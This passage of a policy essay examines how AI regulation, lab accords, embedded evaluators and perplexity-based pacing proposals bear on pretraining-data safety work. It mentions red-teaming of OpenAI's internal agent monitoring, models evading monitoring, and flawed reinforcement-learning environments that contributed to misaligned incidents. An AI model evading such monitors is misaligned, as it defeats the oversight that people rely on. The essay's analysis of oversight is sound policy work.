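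The Code covers pretraining but doesn't require labs to change it. A lab can choose any combination of measures that lowers the risk enough, and a lab that already has good classifiers may see no need to filter its pretraining data.

The Code's main deadline also favours techniques applied late in development. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. If the lab discovers an unacceptable risk while preparing that report, pretraining will have ended long before. The lab could retrain a classifier in days, but filtering the data and pretraining again would delay the release by months. However, the Code also covers decisions about whether to continue development, so a regulator could press labs to assess the risks of their pretraining data before they train on it. That would encourage filtering more than listing it as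 an example does.

Little public evidence suggests that the Code has changed what labs remove from their data. OpenAI disclosed its filter for hazardous knowledge eleven months before the Code came out, and recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention such a filter, although the reports to the AI Office may contain more. EU law has so far had a clearer effect on disclosure, since it made OpenAI publish a summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data.

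### The White House accord

In the United States, the main commitment is a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

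1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

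The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The administration has since added deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

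"During training" is broad enough to include pretraining, but the accord calls for companies to monitor their models, which they could do during pretraining without changing the data. An auditor assessing a lab's controls will also start from the ones it already has, so a lab that doesn't filter its data will have no filter to test. The minimum standards could change this, for example by requiring labs to record what they remove from pretraining data and measure what knowledge remains in the base model. Until the standards exist, the accord gives labs more reason to improve monitoring than to work on pretraining.

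### Evaluators inside the labs

Some outside evaluators have gained much closer access to labs. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

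It is unclear whether either arrangement covers pretraining decisions. Employee-like access could let METR's staff see which filters Anthropic tested and why it rejected them, which is evidence about crowding out that outsiders lack. At OpenAI, whether pretraining decisions are covered depends on the scope of each agreement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains measurements of pretraining loss. Calvin says he has no inside information. Even if he is right, seeing those figures would not give METR a say in what a model trains on.

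Outside testing may already have changed how OpenAI monitors its models. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026). But a lab can extend monitoring without retraining anything. If evaluators found a flaw in the pretraining data, the lab might not be able to correct it until it trained its next base model.

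### Why open weights need lasting safeguards

How a lab releases a model can put more pressure on the lab than an auditor does. With a closed service, the lab keeps the model on its own servers, so it can read what users ask, update a classifier when attackers find a new trick, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Users can fine-tune the model only if the lab lets them, and only with the lab's tools.

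A company that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these options. If it finds a weakness a week later, it can release a better version, but the old copies will still work. Quick iteration therefore helps only until the release. After that, protection has to come from the parameters themselves and survive whatever training other people do. Filtering the training data is a strong candidate because it resists fine-tuning better than safeguards added later.

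This creates a need for slow methods, but customers may not demand them. Someone who downloads a model gains little from its resistance to tampering, and the people an attacker might harm are mostly not customers. A developer will therefore use these methods only if it cares about its reputation or about misuse, or if it faces legal pressure. The Code of Practice provides some of that pressure by asking for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. A classifier that any user can delete would hardly qualify. Developers have still responded unevenly, since gpt-oss had a filter for hazardous knowledge and Beam apparently did not.

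Labs face little of this pressure with closed models, and filtering would remove knowledge that they can sell to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The main exception is theft. If someone stole a closed model's weights, its external safeguards would be as useless as an open model's, so a lab that expects theft has a reason to want safeguards that last.

### Proposals to pace development by pretraining loss

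A more ambitious idea is to slow the arrival of stronger base models. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

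In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a way to measure progress for this purpose. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. If p is the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, then:

loss = average of −log p

perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki suggests that labs adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

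OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that was kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted a line to the results and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. If a limit were set 0.05 below a lab's current level, the lab would reach it in less than four months at the new pace, compared with more than two years at the old one.

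Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss alone would have three drawbacks. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the details.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

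Labs could also easily evade the limit by changing their training to make loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could be extremely capable. They think outside auditors would need to read labs' pretraining code and datasets to catch subtler tricks. Those auditors could also see what labs filter out of their data, which would itself be useful for safety.

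Finally, labs might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan wants labs to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

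Neither proposal has been adopted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has linked limits on perplexity to the White House accord, under which companies agreed to develop shared standards, but the accord contains no such limit. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't name anyone to judge whether a lab has complied.

### Would more time let slow methods catch up?

The best reason to think pacing would help is that longer gaps between base models would let safety teams learn from more tests of changes to pretraining. A full test of one change on a model the size of GPT-4.5 might take four to seven months, including the pretraining run and about a month of reinforcement learning. If a lab started a new base model every six months, a safety team would get roughly one result before the lab had to choose the next dataset. With eighteen months between models, the team would get about three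 or four results and could use each one to improve the next attempt.

But quick methods would get more time too. The table adds a second year to the earlier made-up example, which allowed 50 quick rounds or two slow ones a year.

| Time available | Failures left by the quick method | Failures left by the slow method | Quick method, if it stalls after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 22% | 36% | 40% |
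| Two years | 5% | 13% | 40% |

The extra year doesn't let the slow method catch up if both methods keep improving at the same rate, but it puts the slow method well ahead if the quick one has run out of easy improvements. Pacing would therefore help slow methods most where quick methods have stopped improving or can't address the failures that matter.

Labs also need computing power to make use of the time. A limit on loss would stop a lab from training a stronger base model, but the lab could still train new models of the permitted strength on different data. Chips reserved for the next big run could go to full-scale tests of filters or alignment pretraining. The lab could equally use them for reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears. Or it could use them to find better training methods, a possibility that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also takes from Anthropic's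 response. More reinforcement learning would also increase the computing power needed for each full test of a pretraining change.

OpenAI's recent history offers a rough precedent. Mowshowitz points out that its base models hardly improved by this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (GPT-4.5 was an exception). OpenAI did adopt a filter for hazardous knowledge in that period, but it mainly improved its models through post-training, and most of the research on alignment pretraining came later and from elsewhere. The comparison is limited because OpenAI hadn't agreed to wait and had no safety milestone to reach before it could continue. Still, it shows that a lab can leave its base models almost unchanged for years without using the time to make them safer.

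The choice of milestone also matters. Pachocki's milestone depends on people's ability to understand and monitor AI, so it would reward interpretability tools and monitors, many of which labs can already improve quickly. To reward slower methods, a milestone would have to include something they do well, such as keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model even after a set amount of further training.

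Larsen and colleagues warn that a pause could create an "overhang", in which labs keep discovering better training methods during the pause and then use them all at once when it ends. A filter developed on models permitted during the pause might then have to work on a far stronger one. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because even a temporary delay provides extra time, and they propose restricting improvements in pretraining methods too.

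### How rules could backfire

A rule might require a method before anyone knows how to make it work. If regulators had told labs to use whichever data filter scored best in tests, Anthropic would have had to use the two-step filter that slightly increased its model's knowledge of weapons. The Code avoids this problem by giving examples of techniques rather than requiring them. The drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu also calls for continuing guidance and, in exceptional cases, emergency updates. Independent experiments on public computers could test a method before regulators require it.

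Leaving the choice to labs makes it easier for them to do very little. A sentence in a model report about filtering could describe a carefully tested system or a short list of banned words. It is also much easier to check that a filter ran than what the model learned despite it. Rules could instead require a result, such as a maximum score on hazardous-knowledge questions after an auditor has fine-tuned the model. This would reward filtering only if it worked, and would let labs use something better. Regulators would have to keep the questions secret and update them, since labs would have a strong incentive to train for the test.

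Uneven adoption especially worries supporters of regulation. If only careful labs follow demanding standards, they will fall behind less careful ones, which will attract more investment and may build the most powerful models. This is a serious objection to voluntary promises such as the accord. It applies less to binding law, which covers companies whether or not they sign anything, provided regulators can identify the models the law should cover.

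Regulators may find it harder to reach some labs as pretraining gets cheaper. The AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations, and the Code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers to be covered. At the chip speed and price used earlier for frontier models, that much computing costs about $16 million, while Magic's base model cost $4 million. Unless regulators also look at what models can do, some of the labs they most need to reach could fall below the threshold.
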